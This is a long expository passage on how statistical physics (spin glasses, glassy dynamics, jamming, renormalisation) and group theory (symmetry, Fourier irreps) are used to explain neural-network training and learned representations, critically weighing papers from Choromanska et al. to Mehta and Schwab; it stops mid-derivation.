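# Statistical physics and group-theoretic accounts of deep learning: what they claim to explain

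## What learned representations are, and what would count as explaining them

Deep learning fits functions to data using artificial neural networks with many layers. It underlies current language models, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers found most of its methods by trial and error, and theorists have since tried to work out why the methods succeed and what the networks learn. One family of explanations borrows from statistical physics, the study of systems with very many interacting parts, and treats a network as something like a disordered magnet. Another borrows from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and treats a network as learning which changes to an input leave the right answer the same, or how such changes combine.

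### From input to hidden activity

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers made of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to the sum. For layer $\ell$ as a whole,

$$a^{(\ell)} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right),$$

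where $a^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activities in the layer, $W^{(\ell)}$ the table of weights and $b^{(\ell)}$ the constants. The last layer gives the output. The layers in between are hidden: the data fix what goes in and what ought to come out, and leave the middle open. The pattern of activity that a trained network's hidden layers assign to an input is its learned representation of that input. A feature is a property of the input that a hidden unit, or a direction in a hidden layer, responds to. This is a working definition; Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count a formal one among the field's open problems.

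The smallest useful example is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let $\phi$ be a step function, 0 below zero and 1 above. A single unit with weights 1 and 1 and constant −1.5 then computes "both are on". *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) notes that no single unit computes exclusive or. Two hidden units are enough, and more than one pair works. In network A the hidden units respond to "at least one is on" and "both are on", while in network B they respond to "only the first is on" and "only the second is on".

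| Input | Hidden activity in A | Hidden activity in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks agree on every input and have different features.

A person can set these weights by hand. For larger networks the weights come from training, which starts from random values and lowers a loss, for instance the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

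$$w \rightarrow w - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm finds all the derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the last layer. A step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so it has no slope to follow. Trained networks therefore use functions with usable slopes.

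The loss as a function of all the weights is the loss surface, which can be pictured as a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so it could stall at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The index of a critical point is its number of downhill directions, so a mountain pass has index 1 and the bottom of a valley has index 0. Elementary calculus does not rule out a surface in billions of dimensions with countless valleys where the loss is still high, yet training usually succeeds. Large networks also have enough weights to fit their training examples in many ways, most of which could be useless on new inputs. Simon and colleagues observe that networks train and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee. They attribute the difficulty of explaining this to the complexity of networks rather than to hidden information,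 since anyone running the experiment can record every weight and every activity.

Why networks learn useful features is a separate question. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it does not explicitly require a hidden unit to respond to an edge or to the subject of a sentence. The loss can even fall while the hidden layers stay almost the same. For example, if a network's output is multiplied by a large constant before training, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data. Theorists track changes inside the network with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs there. One common kernel measures how much a weight change that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. In the lazy regime, the kernel stays as it was at the start of training, while in the feature-learning regime it changes to fit the task.

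### Spins, energy and blocks

Statistical physics began when physicists gave up following single particles and settled for a coarser description, as *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) recounts. Its standard toy is a set of spins, tiny magnets that each point up (+1) or down (−1). A coupling $J_{ij}$ joins spins $i$ and $j$, and the energy, or Hamiltonian, is

$$E = -\sum_{(ij)} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

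A positive coupling lowers the energy when two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they disagree. At a given temperature, the Boltzmann distribution assigns each configuration the probability $e^{-\beta E}/Z$, where $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two spins with coupling $J=1$, all four configurations are equally likely at infinite temperature ($\beta=0$), so the spins agree half the time. At $\beta=1$ they agree about 88% of the time, and near absolute zero they almost always agree.

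If three spins in a triangle have couplings +1, +1 and −1, no configuration satisfies all three couplings. Satisfying both +1 couplings makes all the spins agree, which violates the −1 coupling. The lowest possible energy is therefore −1 instead of −3, and six of the eight configurations have it, compared with two when all the couplings are +1. Physicists call this conflict between couplings frustration. A spin glass is a model of many such spins with couplings that are chosen at random and then fixed, so that no configuration can satisfy them all. Its low-energy configurations can be very numerous and very different from one another.

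Papers map this physics onto neural networks in two ways. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) matches spins with artificial neurons and couplings with the weights between them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) instead matches the weights with the microscopic variables and the loss with the energy. Comparisons of loss surfaces with spin glasses use the second mapping, in which the weights change while the training data stay fixed and take the place of the random couplings.

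A phase transition is an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system as some quantity, such as temperature, varies smoothly. Suppose that every spin is coupled equally, and weakly, to every other. Each one then responds to the average $m$ of all of them, and for a very large number of spins that average has to satisfy

$$m = \tanh(\beta m).$$

For $\beta$ up to 1, the only solution is $m=0$, with as many spins up as down. Above 1, two more solutions appear. At $\beta=1.5$ they are about +0.86 and −0.86, which means most of the spins have lined up. The quantity $m$ is the order parameter, the one measured number that distinguishes the two phases. The change is strictly sharp only for infinitely many spins, though Hohm points out that a bucket of water, with some $10^{25}$ molecules, freezes sharply enough for all practical purposes. Pei finds no standard neural-network term that corresponds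 to an order parameter, so a theorist who describes a phase transition in learning has to say which quantity is the order parameter.

Coarse-graining replaces many fine-scale variables with fewer variables that summarise them. For example, we can divide a 4 by 4 grid of spins into 2 by 2 blocks and replace each block with one spin that takes the majority sign, with ties broken at random. This reduces sixteen spins to four, and 65,536 possible configurations to 16. We then shrink the grid so that neighbouring block spins are as far apart as neighbouring spins were originally, and work out which couplings between block spins would reproduce the probabilities of the block patterns. Repeating these steps is called the renormalisation group (RG).

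The sums for blocks soon become unwieldy, but a chain of spins allows an exact version in which one removes every other spin. Write $K$ for $\beta J$. Summing over a removed spin gives $2\cosh 2K$ if its two neighbours agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between those neighbours has to produce the same ratio, $e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K$, and so

$$K' = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\cosh 2K .$$

Starting from $K=1$, successive steps give about 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. At large scales the chain looks like a row of independent spins, and it has no phase transition.

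On a square grid the same procedure creates new couplings. Hohm keeps only the coupling $K$ between nearest neighbours and a coupling $L$ between diagonal ones, and approximates a step by $K'=2K^2+L$ and $L'=K^2$. The values $K=1/3$, $L=1/9$ do not change under this rule. A small displacement from them has one part, called relevant, that grows by a factor of 1.72 at each step, and another, called irrelevant, that shrinks to 0.39 of its size and changes sign. Two magnets that differ only in irrelevant respects behave alike at large scales, so the method appeals to anyone who hopes that most details of a network do not matter.

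### Shifts on a clock face

Despite its name, the renormalisation group (RG) is not a group. The transformations in a group can be composed and undone, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that the RG has no inverse. For example, knowing the majority value of four spins is not enough to recover all four.

The shifts of a clock hand form a group. On a 12-hour clock, a shift by 5 hours followed by a shift by 9 is the same as a shift by 2, and a shift by 7 undoes a shift by 5. Composing shifts on a clock with $p$ hours is modular addition, a task researchers often train small networks on.

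If a clock face has a lamp at each hour and some of the lamps are lit, the number of lit lamps stays the same when the pattern rotates, so it is invariant. The set of lit lamps whose clockwise neighbour is also lit rotates with the pattern, so it is equivariant. In the two networks for exclusive or, swapping the inputs leaves the hidden activity unchanged in A, where it is invariant, but exchanges the activities of the two hidden units in B, where it is equivariant. The output is invariant in both. Invariance discards information, so it helps only where the transformation leaves the right answer unchanged. For example, a digit reader that ignored half-turns would confuse 6 with 9.

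Any pattern of lamp brightness on the clock is a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the face. For a wave of frequency $f$, hour $a$ can be placed on a circle at the angle $2\pi fa/12$. A shift by $k$ hours then turns the circle by $2\pi fk/12$, which can be written as a 2 by 2 rotation matrix. For $f=1$ the hours spread evenly around the circle, for $f=2$ opposite hours such as 1 and 7 land on the same point, and for $f=0$ nothing moves. These Fourier frequencies are the irreducible representations, or irreps, of the group, which are the smallest building blocks for writing it as matrices. (With complex numbers, the single factor $e^{2\pi i fk/12}$ replaces the matrix.) A shift changes the phase of each wave but not its strength, so the strengths are invariant and the phases equivariant. Composing two shifts adds their angles, which makes these waves a natural tool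 for modular addition.

The word "representation" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. Mathematicians use it for a way of writing a group's elements as matrices, and machine-learning researchers use it for the activity in a hidden layer. A network may well have hidden units that respond to an irreducible representation, or "irrep", and then both meanings apply to the same numbers. Below, "learned representation" refers to hidden activity and "irrep" to the matrices.

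### Kinds of claim, and how to test them

An analogy is a resemblance that suggests questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, following the philosopher Mary Hesse, distinguishes the properties two things share, the properties they don't share, and the properties not yet known to belong to either group. Some differences between a loss and an energy are already clear. Huang and Deng say the loss is not strictly a Hamiltonian, because it depends on the data and typically changes with the training procedure.

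A formal mapping is stricter because the same mathematics must describe both systems, as one equation describes both a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. The memory network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982 has exactly the same energy function as a spin glass, with the couplings renamed as weights. Theorems about one system carry over to the other, but only for networks that meet the mapping's conditions.

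A solvable model is a network simplified so that we can calculate how it learns. The best-known example is the deep linear network, which omits the function $\phi$, so each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. Such a model shows how a behaviour could arise, but not whether it arises that way in networks that include $\phi$.

A measured mechanism is a claim about trained networks themselves. To establish one, investigators identify the features, trace how later layers combine them, and show that the output depends on them.

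Much of the disagreement about these theories comes from mistaking one kind of claim for another. Four tests help distinguish the kinds of claim.

1. Do the assumptions hold in networks as people train them? Derivations often need infinite width, independent weights or random data. An infinite limit is harmless if real networks come closer to it as they grow, which one can check by training at several widths. Data are harder to idealise, because photographs and sentences are full of structure, and *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* calls for a new chapter of spin-glass theory to deal with it.

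2. Does the account concern hidden features, or only the loss? Networks A and B have the same loss on every data set, so no theory of the loss alone could tell them apart. An account of why training reaches a low loss may be correct and still leave the learned representation unexplained.

3. Does it predict numbers that nobody put in? A curve with enough adjustable constants will fit almost any measurement. A theory earns more credit by giving the value of an exponent, or the training-set size at which a feature appears, before anyone has measured it. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) makes a similar demand when it asks for "a concrete analytical advantage" beyond qualitative analogies and formal constructions.

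4. Does changing the supposed cause change the result? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as handles for manipulating their effects. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring one on. If a symmetry in the data produces a feature, then breaking the symmetry and leaving everything else alone should alter the feature. If a network adds numbers by means of one Fourier frequency, then erasing that frequency from its hidden activity should spoil the sums, and erasing a frequency it does not use should leave them intact.

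## The loss surface as the energy of a spin glass

Hopfield's memory network shares its energy with the spin glass, but nobody trains it. Its units are spins, each connected to every other, and a formula sets the couplings from a list of patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$ that somebody wants to store:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i^1\xi_j^1+\xi_i^2\xi_j^2+\dots+\xi_i^P\xi_j^P}{N}.$$

A pair of the $N$ units gets a positive coupling if the two agree in most patterns and a negative one if they usually disagree. Recall starts from a damaged pattern and flips one unit at a time whenever the flip lowers the energy. If the network stores a single pattern, that pattern satisfies every coupling, and a copy with fewer than half its units wrong returns to it. With many patterns, the same couplings have to meet conflicting requirements, and the energy then has minima that match none of the patterns. Daniel Amit,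 Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that a large network recalls random patterns with few errors up to about 0.14 patterns per unit, and that recall collapses beyond that.

That network has no hidden layer and no loss function, and its weights are fixed. A theory of training must use the other mapping, which treats the weights as the spins.

### From paths to couplings

The small networks of the 1980s and 1990s had a reputation for getting stuck in training, while large networks trained from different random starts tend to end up about equally good. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to explain this by the shape of the loss surface. Their network has one output and $H$ layers of weights, and therefore $H-1$ hidden layers. Its units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which apply $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, so each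 unit either passes its sum on unchanged or gives zero.

For any one input, the output is then a sum over paths. A path starts at one input number, goes through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. If every unit along it is on, it contributes the input number multiplied by all the weights it passes:

$$Y = q\sum_{i}\sum_{j} X_{i,j}\,A_{i,j}\prod_{k=1}^{H} w^{(k)}_{i,j}.$$

Here $i$ labels the input numbers and $j$ labels the paths that leave each one. $X_{i,j}$ is the input number, $A_{i,j}$ is 1 for an active path and 0 for an inactive one, and $q$ is a scale factor. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units each has 20,100 weights and a million paths.

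Up to this point the formula is exact. Turning it into a spin glass takes five assumptions:

1. Random activity. Every path is active with the same probability $\rho$, whatever the input. Averaging over the activity replaces each $A_{i,j}$ with $\rho$.
2. Gaussian inputs. Each $X_{i,j}$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Redundancy. The network would do almost as well with only $\Lambda$ distinct weight values, where $\Lambda$ is the $H$-th root of the number of paths.
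4. Uniformity. The distinct values are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of $H$ of them turns up on the same number of paths. With this choice of $\Lambda$, that number is one.
5. Spherical constraint. The squares of the distinct weights have a fixed average, which confines them to the surface of a sphere.

The loss also has to become linear in the output. For the absolute loss $|Y_t-Y|$, Choromanska and colleagues place the labels $Y_t$ at plus and minus the largest value the simplified output can reach, so the difference inside the bars never changes sign. For the hinge loss $\max(0,1-Y_tY)$, they replace the maximum with a coin flip that is independent of the output. In both cases the loss, apart from constants, becomes

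$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\,w_{i_1}w_{i_2}\cdots w_{i_H}.$$

Physicists call this the energy of the spherical $H$-spin glass. The couplings join spins in pairs when $H=2$, as in the magnets described earlier, and in threes when $H=3$. Unlike in those magnets, a spin can take any real value.

The argument relies heavily on the weights being redundant. In the example above, $\Lambda$ is the cube root of a million, so 100 spins stand in for 20,100 weights, and more than 99% of the weights must be dispensable. Earlier experiments had found that up to 95% are. Choromanska and colleagues also trained a network whose weights could take only three values, and it lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. They prove that the reduced network's predictions stay close to the original's: if the two disagree on 1% of examples, their predictions correlate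 at 0.96 or better. But networks with similar outputs need not have similar critical points, because critical points depend on slopes.

### A narrow band of minima

The reward for all this is a set of theorems that already existed. The mathematicians Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý had counted the critical points of the $H$-spin energy by index, using the statistics of large random matrices. Their results hold as $\Lambda$ goes to infinity, and they turn on a threshold,

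$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}},$$

which is about 1.63 for $H=3$. A critical point whose loss lies above $-\Lambda E_\infty$ is almost certainly a saddle with a great many downhill directions. The lowest point on the whole surface lies near $-\Lambda E_0$, and for $H=3$ the formulas give $E_0\approx 1.66$. Local minima are therefore confined to a band between about $-1.66\Lambda$ and $-1.63\Lambda$, and the worst of them is within 2% of the best.

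The lowest layer of the band, just above the global minimum, contains only minima. The next layer also contains saddles of index 1, the one after that adds saddles of index 2, and so on. The layers get thinner towards the threshold. At each level within the band, minima outnumber saddles by a factor that grows exponentially with $\Lambda$. The band holds a tiny share of all critical points. For $H=3$ and $\Lambda=1000$, the leading exponential terms give around $10^{150}$ on the whole surface and fewer than a million in the band.

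If a loss surface looked like this, gradient descent would pass the high saddles, which have many downhill directions, and stop near the threshold where minima begin to appear. Reaching the global minimum from there would mean crossing barriers with height proportional to $\Lambda$, which takes exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues think this hardly matters, because the global minimum often overfits. They only conjecture that training ends in the band, since their theorems count critical points and don't describe the path training takes.

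Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. For each of five sizes from 25 to 500 hidden units, they trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer from random starting weights, by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a random batch of examples at each step. They ran the same procedure on simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins. In both cases the final losses bunched together as the system grew. At the points where networks of up to 100 hidden units came to rest, only around 1% of directions led downhill. The correlation between a network's training loss and its test loss fell steadily with size:

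| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of training with test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

So lowering the training loss a little further helps less in a large network. But part of the fall in correlation is expected, because a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities varies over a narrower range.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the spin-glass picture than it looks. To compare networks of different sizes, Choromanska and colleagues divided the losses by a curve with two constants fitted to the same data. More seriously, the networks they tested have one hidden layer, so $H=2$, and the theory predicts no rugged landscape for them. The 2-spin energy is a quadratic form on a sphere, with a single pair of opposite minima rather than exponentially many critical points. Its band has zero width because $E_0$ and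 $E_\infty$ both equal $\sqrt2$.

### Which assumptions fail

Choromanska and colleagues call some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". In the same year, Choromanska, Yann LeCun and Ben Arous published a separate paper that listed the assumptions and posed an open problem, which was to derive the connection without the unrealistic ones. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, write that the assumptions "do not hold". The clearest example is the assumption that the inputs are independent. In the example network, 10,000 paths leave each input number and all carry the same value, but the derivation uses a separate value for each path.

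Measurements also count against the assumption that units switch on at random with one common probability. If it held, each unit would be on for about the same share of inputs, and each input would turn on about the same share of units. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, measured both shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, on MNIST digits and on pure noise. The share of units that an input turned on was fairly constant in most of the ReLU networks. The share of inputs that turned on a given unit varied widely from unit to unit, except in an untrained, fully connected network given noise. They conclude that the assumption is "convincingly violated" in some realistic cases.

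Baskerville and colleagues also worried that the result might depend on using ReLUs. They approximated other nonlinear functions with straight pieces and redid the count, which added one non-random term to the energy. The thresholds and exponential growth rates stayed the same, and the layers barely changed. The layer that originally allowed saddles up to index $k$ now allows them up to index $k+2$. They take this to mean that the derivation is more robust than it seemed, but also that it misses the effect of the activation function, which makes a real difference to how networks train and which a theory of training should account for.

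Depth does have an effect in Littwin and Wolf's version for residual networks, in which a layer's input can also skip the layer. Paths then have different lengths, and the energy becomes a mixture of terms that join one spin, two spins, three spins and so on. With a common choice of starting weights, the dominant terms have a length of $\rho/(1+\rho)$ times the depth, where $\rho$ is now the chance that a single unit is on. For $\rho=\tfrac12$ that is a third of the depth. As training increases the scale of the weights, longer paths come to dominate. The learned scale factors did grow in a ten-layer network trained to tell apart 50 clusters of points. The original mapping could not make this prediction about real networks, though the prediction rests on most of the same assumptions.

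One can also check the surface directly through the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes its curvature. The spin-glass model implies that the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues is a semicircle. Baskerville and colleagues point out, citing other groups' measurements, that in real networks most eigenvalues lie near zero and a few lie far from the rest. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (Baskerville, 2023) reports that random-matrix statistics still appear locally, in the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, even where the predicted overall distribution is wrong.

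### Training compared with a cooling glass

A model with unrealistic assumptions can still be useful if it correctly predicts behaviour, and physicists have learned a lot from idealized magnets. The spin-glass model predicts that training should stop at a threshold above the bottom of the loss surface. The opposing view is that large networks have no bad minima in which training could get trapped. Both views explain why large networks end up with similar losses, so comparing final losses cannot show which is right, but observing how the weights move during training might.

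A glass is a liquid that has become too sluggish to find its lowest-energy arrangement. Physicists study how this happens by cooling a system suddenly and tracking how far its parts travel. Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, did the same for $M$ weights in training, measuring the mean squared distance they cover in a time $t$ after a waiting time $t_w$:

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(w_i(t_w)-w_i(t_w+t)\bigr)^2 .$$

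In a system that has settled down, this depends only on $t$, but in a glass it also depends on $t_w$, because the system moves more slowly the longer it has been running. Physicists call this ageing.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network, from a single layer of 10,000 hidden units to an 18-layer residual network, on digits and small colour photographs. At first the loss barely changed. Then it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and during this descent the weights aged like a glass. The ageing does not seem to come from climbing over barriers, because it also appeared in the single-layer network. Other researchers had proved that a similar kind of network has no barriers if its layer is wide enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the ageing to a growing number of directions in which the loss is almost flat. The spherical 3-spin glass slows down for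 much the same reason, so the analogy is good up to this stage.

It breaks down at the end. The 3-spin glass settles among its highest and widest minima, and a system with as many spins as a network has weights would need an exponentially long time to get any lower. The networks reached a loss of almost zero, which is as low as a loss can go. There the ageing stopped, and the weights wandered about the floor, driven by the noise in stochastic gradient descent. (The residual network was still between the two stages when the runs ended.)

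Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut the 10,000 hidden units to 10. This time the loss levelled off well above zero, and the displacement curves developed the plateau that marks a glass trapped in a minimum. This result fits poorly with the mapping, because the mapping's theorems hold in the limit of large networks, but the glassy behaviour appeared in a network too small for its data.

The number of training examples may be the missing ingredient. The $H$-spin energy has two parameters, $\Lambda$ and $H$, and neither of them says how much data there is to fit. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, varied the ratio of weights to examples directly. They trained about ten thousand networks, each with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights, to separate even from odd digits. They also varied the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty on large weights,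 and found two transitions:

- With no penalty, the final loss drops from about $10^{-2}$ to about $10^{-10}$ near 0.18 weights per example, or roughly 11,000 weights for 60,000 images. Below this ratio a network is underparameterised, and above it overparameterised. Even above it, some starting points never reach zero loss.
- When $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.03, the penalty wins and the surface has a single minimum, with every weight at zero. Below that value, networks from different starts end in different minima.

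Kerr Winter and Janssen then added random noise to gradient descent, with the strength of the noise acting as temperature, and measured how long the weights took to drift away from where they were. In a glass, this time rises sharply as the temperature falls towards some value above absolute zero. The networks showed no such rise. In overparameterised networks, the time grew only in inverse proportion to the temperature, as it would if the loss surface were flat. In the other networks, it stopped growing at low temperatures, where the slope of the surface affected the weights more than the noise did. The networks also showed no caging, the stage at which a particle in a glass rattles among its neighbours before it escapes. They suspect that the basins of a loss surface are too irregular in shape to have a typical size, and so cannot act as cages.

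Some glassy traits did appear. The fraction of weights still close to their earlier values fell as time to the power −0.48, compared with −0.5 in a standard theory of glasses. But weights that diffused independently would also give −0.5, because the chance that a random walker in one dimension is still near its starting point falls as one over the square root of time. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of glassy behaviour than it seems. A similar power law in temperature was a by-product of the penalty on large weights. More surprisingly, at low temperatures the weights split into a mobile group and a sluggish one, as particles in a glass do, although weights have no neighbours to collide with. Overparameterised networks trained on colour photographs did not show this split.

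Kerr Winter and Janssen saw ageing in underparameterised and penalised networks but none in overparameterised ones. This is compatible with the earlier measurements by Baity-Jesi and colleagues, who found that ageing stops once a network reaches the bottom of the loss surface. Kerr Winter and Janssen began timing only after an initial stretch of ordinary training, when an overparameterised network is already there.

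### Packed balls and connected valleys

Jamming is a better physical match for the first of these transitions. Soft balls packed loosely in a box don't overlap, so their energy is zero, but if we add too many, some have to overlap and the energy becomes positive. The loss that Kerr Winter and Janssen used has the same form as this energy. A training example adds nothing to the loss if the network gets it right by a sufficient margin. Otherwise it adds half the square of the shortfall, just as an overlap adds half its square to the energy.

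Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and their colleagues had already used this comparison to argue against bad minima. For a network to be stuck at a positive loss, its unsatisfied examples have to constrain the weights in every direction. If there are many more weights than examples, there are too few constraints to do this, and descent can continue to zero loss. They also found that the test error peaks near the transition and then falls slowly as networks get larger. Unlike the $H$-spin energy, this account includes the amount of data from the start, and it places the transition at a ratio of weights to examples, in agreement with the measurements.

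In a rugged spin-glass landscape, high barriers separate the minima. In 2018 two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, searched for curved paths between the weights of pairs of networks trained from different starting points. They found paths along which the loss hardly rises, so the two solutions in each pair lay in the same winding valley. Researchers now call this mode connectivity.

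It is easy to see how spare units open up such paths. Take the networks A and B for exclusive or, described earlier, and put all four of their hidden units side by side in one larger network. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ respond to "at least one is on" and "both are on", and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ respond to "only the first" and "only the second". Then

$$y=(1-s)(a_1-a_2)+s\,(b_1+b_2)$$

is the right answer on every input for every value of $s$. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, the output weights move in a straight line and the loss stays at zero throughout. At one end the output depends only on A's features, and at the other only on B's.

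### Whether hidden features come into it

The two ends of that path lie in the same valley, so even a complete list of critical points would not distinguish A's features from B's. The spin-glass derivation removes features from the model, because it assumes that a hidden unit's activity is independent of the input, and such a unit cannot respond to any property of the input. Baskerville and colleagues measured wide variation from unit to unit, as one would expect if trained units respond to different things, some common and some rare. The derivation's inputs are Gaussian noise, so they contain no edges or strokes for a unit to respond to. The measurements of ageing and jamming use real images, but they track the weights and the loss, not hidden activity. Wide-network kernel theory, a different branch of the same physics, does track how similar inputs are to one another inside the network.

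A recent proposal applies spin-glass ideas to hidden activity itself. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and then rebuilds the input from that code with a second part called the decoder. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, treat the numbers in the code as the spins. They hold the decoder $D$ fixed and give each possible code $\mu$ for an input $x$ the energy

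$$H_x(\mu)=\ell\bigl(x,D(\mu)\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mu-m\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the input. The second pulls codes towards a preferred point $m$, as a magnetic field aligns spins. The order parameter is the overlap between the codes of two inputs, which measures how closely the codes point in the same direction. In a standard variational autoencoder (a kind that can also generate new images from random codes), most codes are nearly at right angles to one another, which Ascárate and colleagues class as a disordered phase. A stronger field gathers the codes into a compact region of the sphere.

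They report that the best results come just short of the point where the field flattens everything into a single basin. On a standard set of small colour photographs, random codes decoded into more convincing images, and reconstruction improved slightly. For spotting unusual pictures from a Mars rover, the score rose from about 0.66 to 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The field's strength is adjustable, so these are the results of an intervention, but they do not depend on spin-glass physics. Ascárate and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which is that when normal examples are close together, an abnormal one lies farther from its nearest neighbours and is easier to detect.

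Their mathematical link to spin glasses is looser than the one from 2015. The proof expands the energy in products of one, two, three and more spins, and shows that the coefficients shrink fast enough if the derivatives of the reconstruction error do. It does not require the coefficients to be random or independent, though that randomness defines a spin glass. Many smooth functions have an expansion of this kind. The proof also keeps the number of spins fixed, while the theorems about thresholds and bands require that number to go to infinity. The overlaps differ from those in a spin glass, which compare two states of one system with one energy function. Here each input has its own energy function, so codes can differ simply because the pictures do.

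In an illustrative run on MNIST, Ascárate and colleagues averaged each code's 128 latent numbers down to three. The codes from the ordered phase then formed visible clusters, while those from the disordered phase formed a shapeless cloud. But a nearest-neighbour classifier using the full codes identified the digit more than 90% of the time in both phases. The order parameter describes how the codes are spread over the sphere, and networks on either side of the transition can learn to tell the digits apart.

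## The layers of a network as steps of renormalisation

Comparisons with the renormalisation group (RG) return to the older mapping, in which a network's units are the spins, whereas comparisons with glasses treat the weights as the spins. The RG comparisons therefore directly concern the activity of hidden units. In an image network, early layers tend to respond to small details and later layers to larger patterns. Each step of the RG also replaces small details with a description on a larger scale, so perhaps each layer carries out one step.

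*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) expressed this resemblance in equations. It considered only unsupervised training, in which a network learns to reproduce the statistics of unlabelled examples. The mathematics is correct, but it establishes much less than a 2020 review, *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics*, suggested. The review presented the result as a very rigorous framework for explaining how deep networks learn.

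### Hidden spins in a magnet and in a network

The physicist Leo Kadanoff, who introduced block spins, also devised an approximate version of the RG for cases where nobody can do the sums exactly. It starts with visible spins $v$ whose energy, in units of the temperature, is $H(v)$. It then adds a smaller number of hidden spins $h$ and a function $T(v,h)$ that couples the two sets. Summing over the visible spins leaves an energy for the hidden ones alone:

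$$e^{-H^{RG}(h)}=\sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)}.$$

Under the majority rule described earlier, $e^{T}$ is simply the probability that a block spin takes the value $h$, given the spins in its block. It is 1 for the majority sign, 0 for the opposite sign and ½ in a tie. Probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}=1\quad\text{for every } v.$$

Mehta and Schwab call a transformation exact if it meets this condition, because adding the hidden spins then leaves the probabilities of the visible ones unchanged. Most useful choices of $T$ are not exact. Physicists choose a manageable form with adjustable parameters and tune the parameters until the visible and hidden systems have nearly the same free energy. A system's free energy is $-\ln\sum e^{-H}$, with the sum taken over all its configurations.

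A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) also has visible and hidden spins. Each visible unit connects to each hidden unit, and no unit connects to another in its own layer. The energy and the probabilities are

$$E(v,h)=-\sum_{i,j} v_i w_{ij} h_j-\sum_j b_j h_j-\sum_i c_i v_i,\qquad p(v,h)=\frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{\mathcal Z},$$

where $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ and $c_i$ are constants, and $\mathcal Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants to bring $p(v)$, the probability of a visible pattern, close to its probability $P(v)$ in the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

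$$D=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{p(v)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its exact slope involves a sum over every possible configuration. Practitioners therefore use a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which compares the data with the network's own reconstructions of them. To build a deep network, they train one RBM on the data, use its hidden activity as the data for a second RBM, and so on.

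Now let the data be spin configurations from a magnet, so that $P(v)$ is proportional to $e^{-H(v)}$. Mehta and Schwab make the identification

$$T(v,h)=-E(v,h)+H(v).$$

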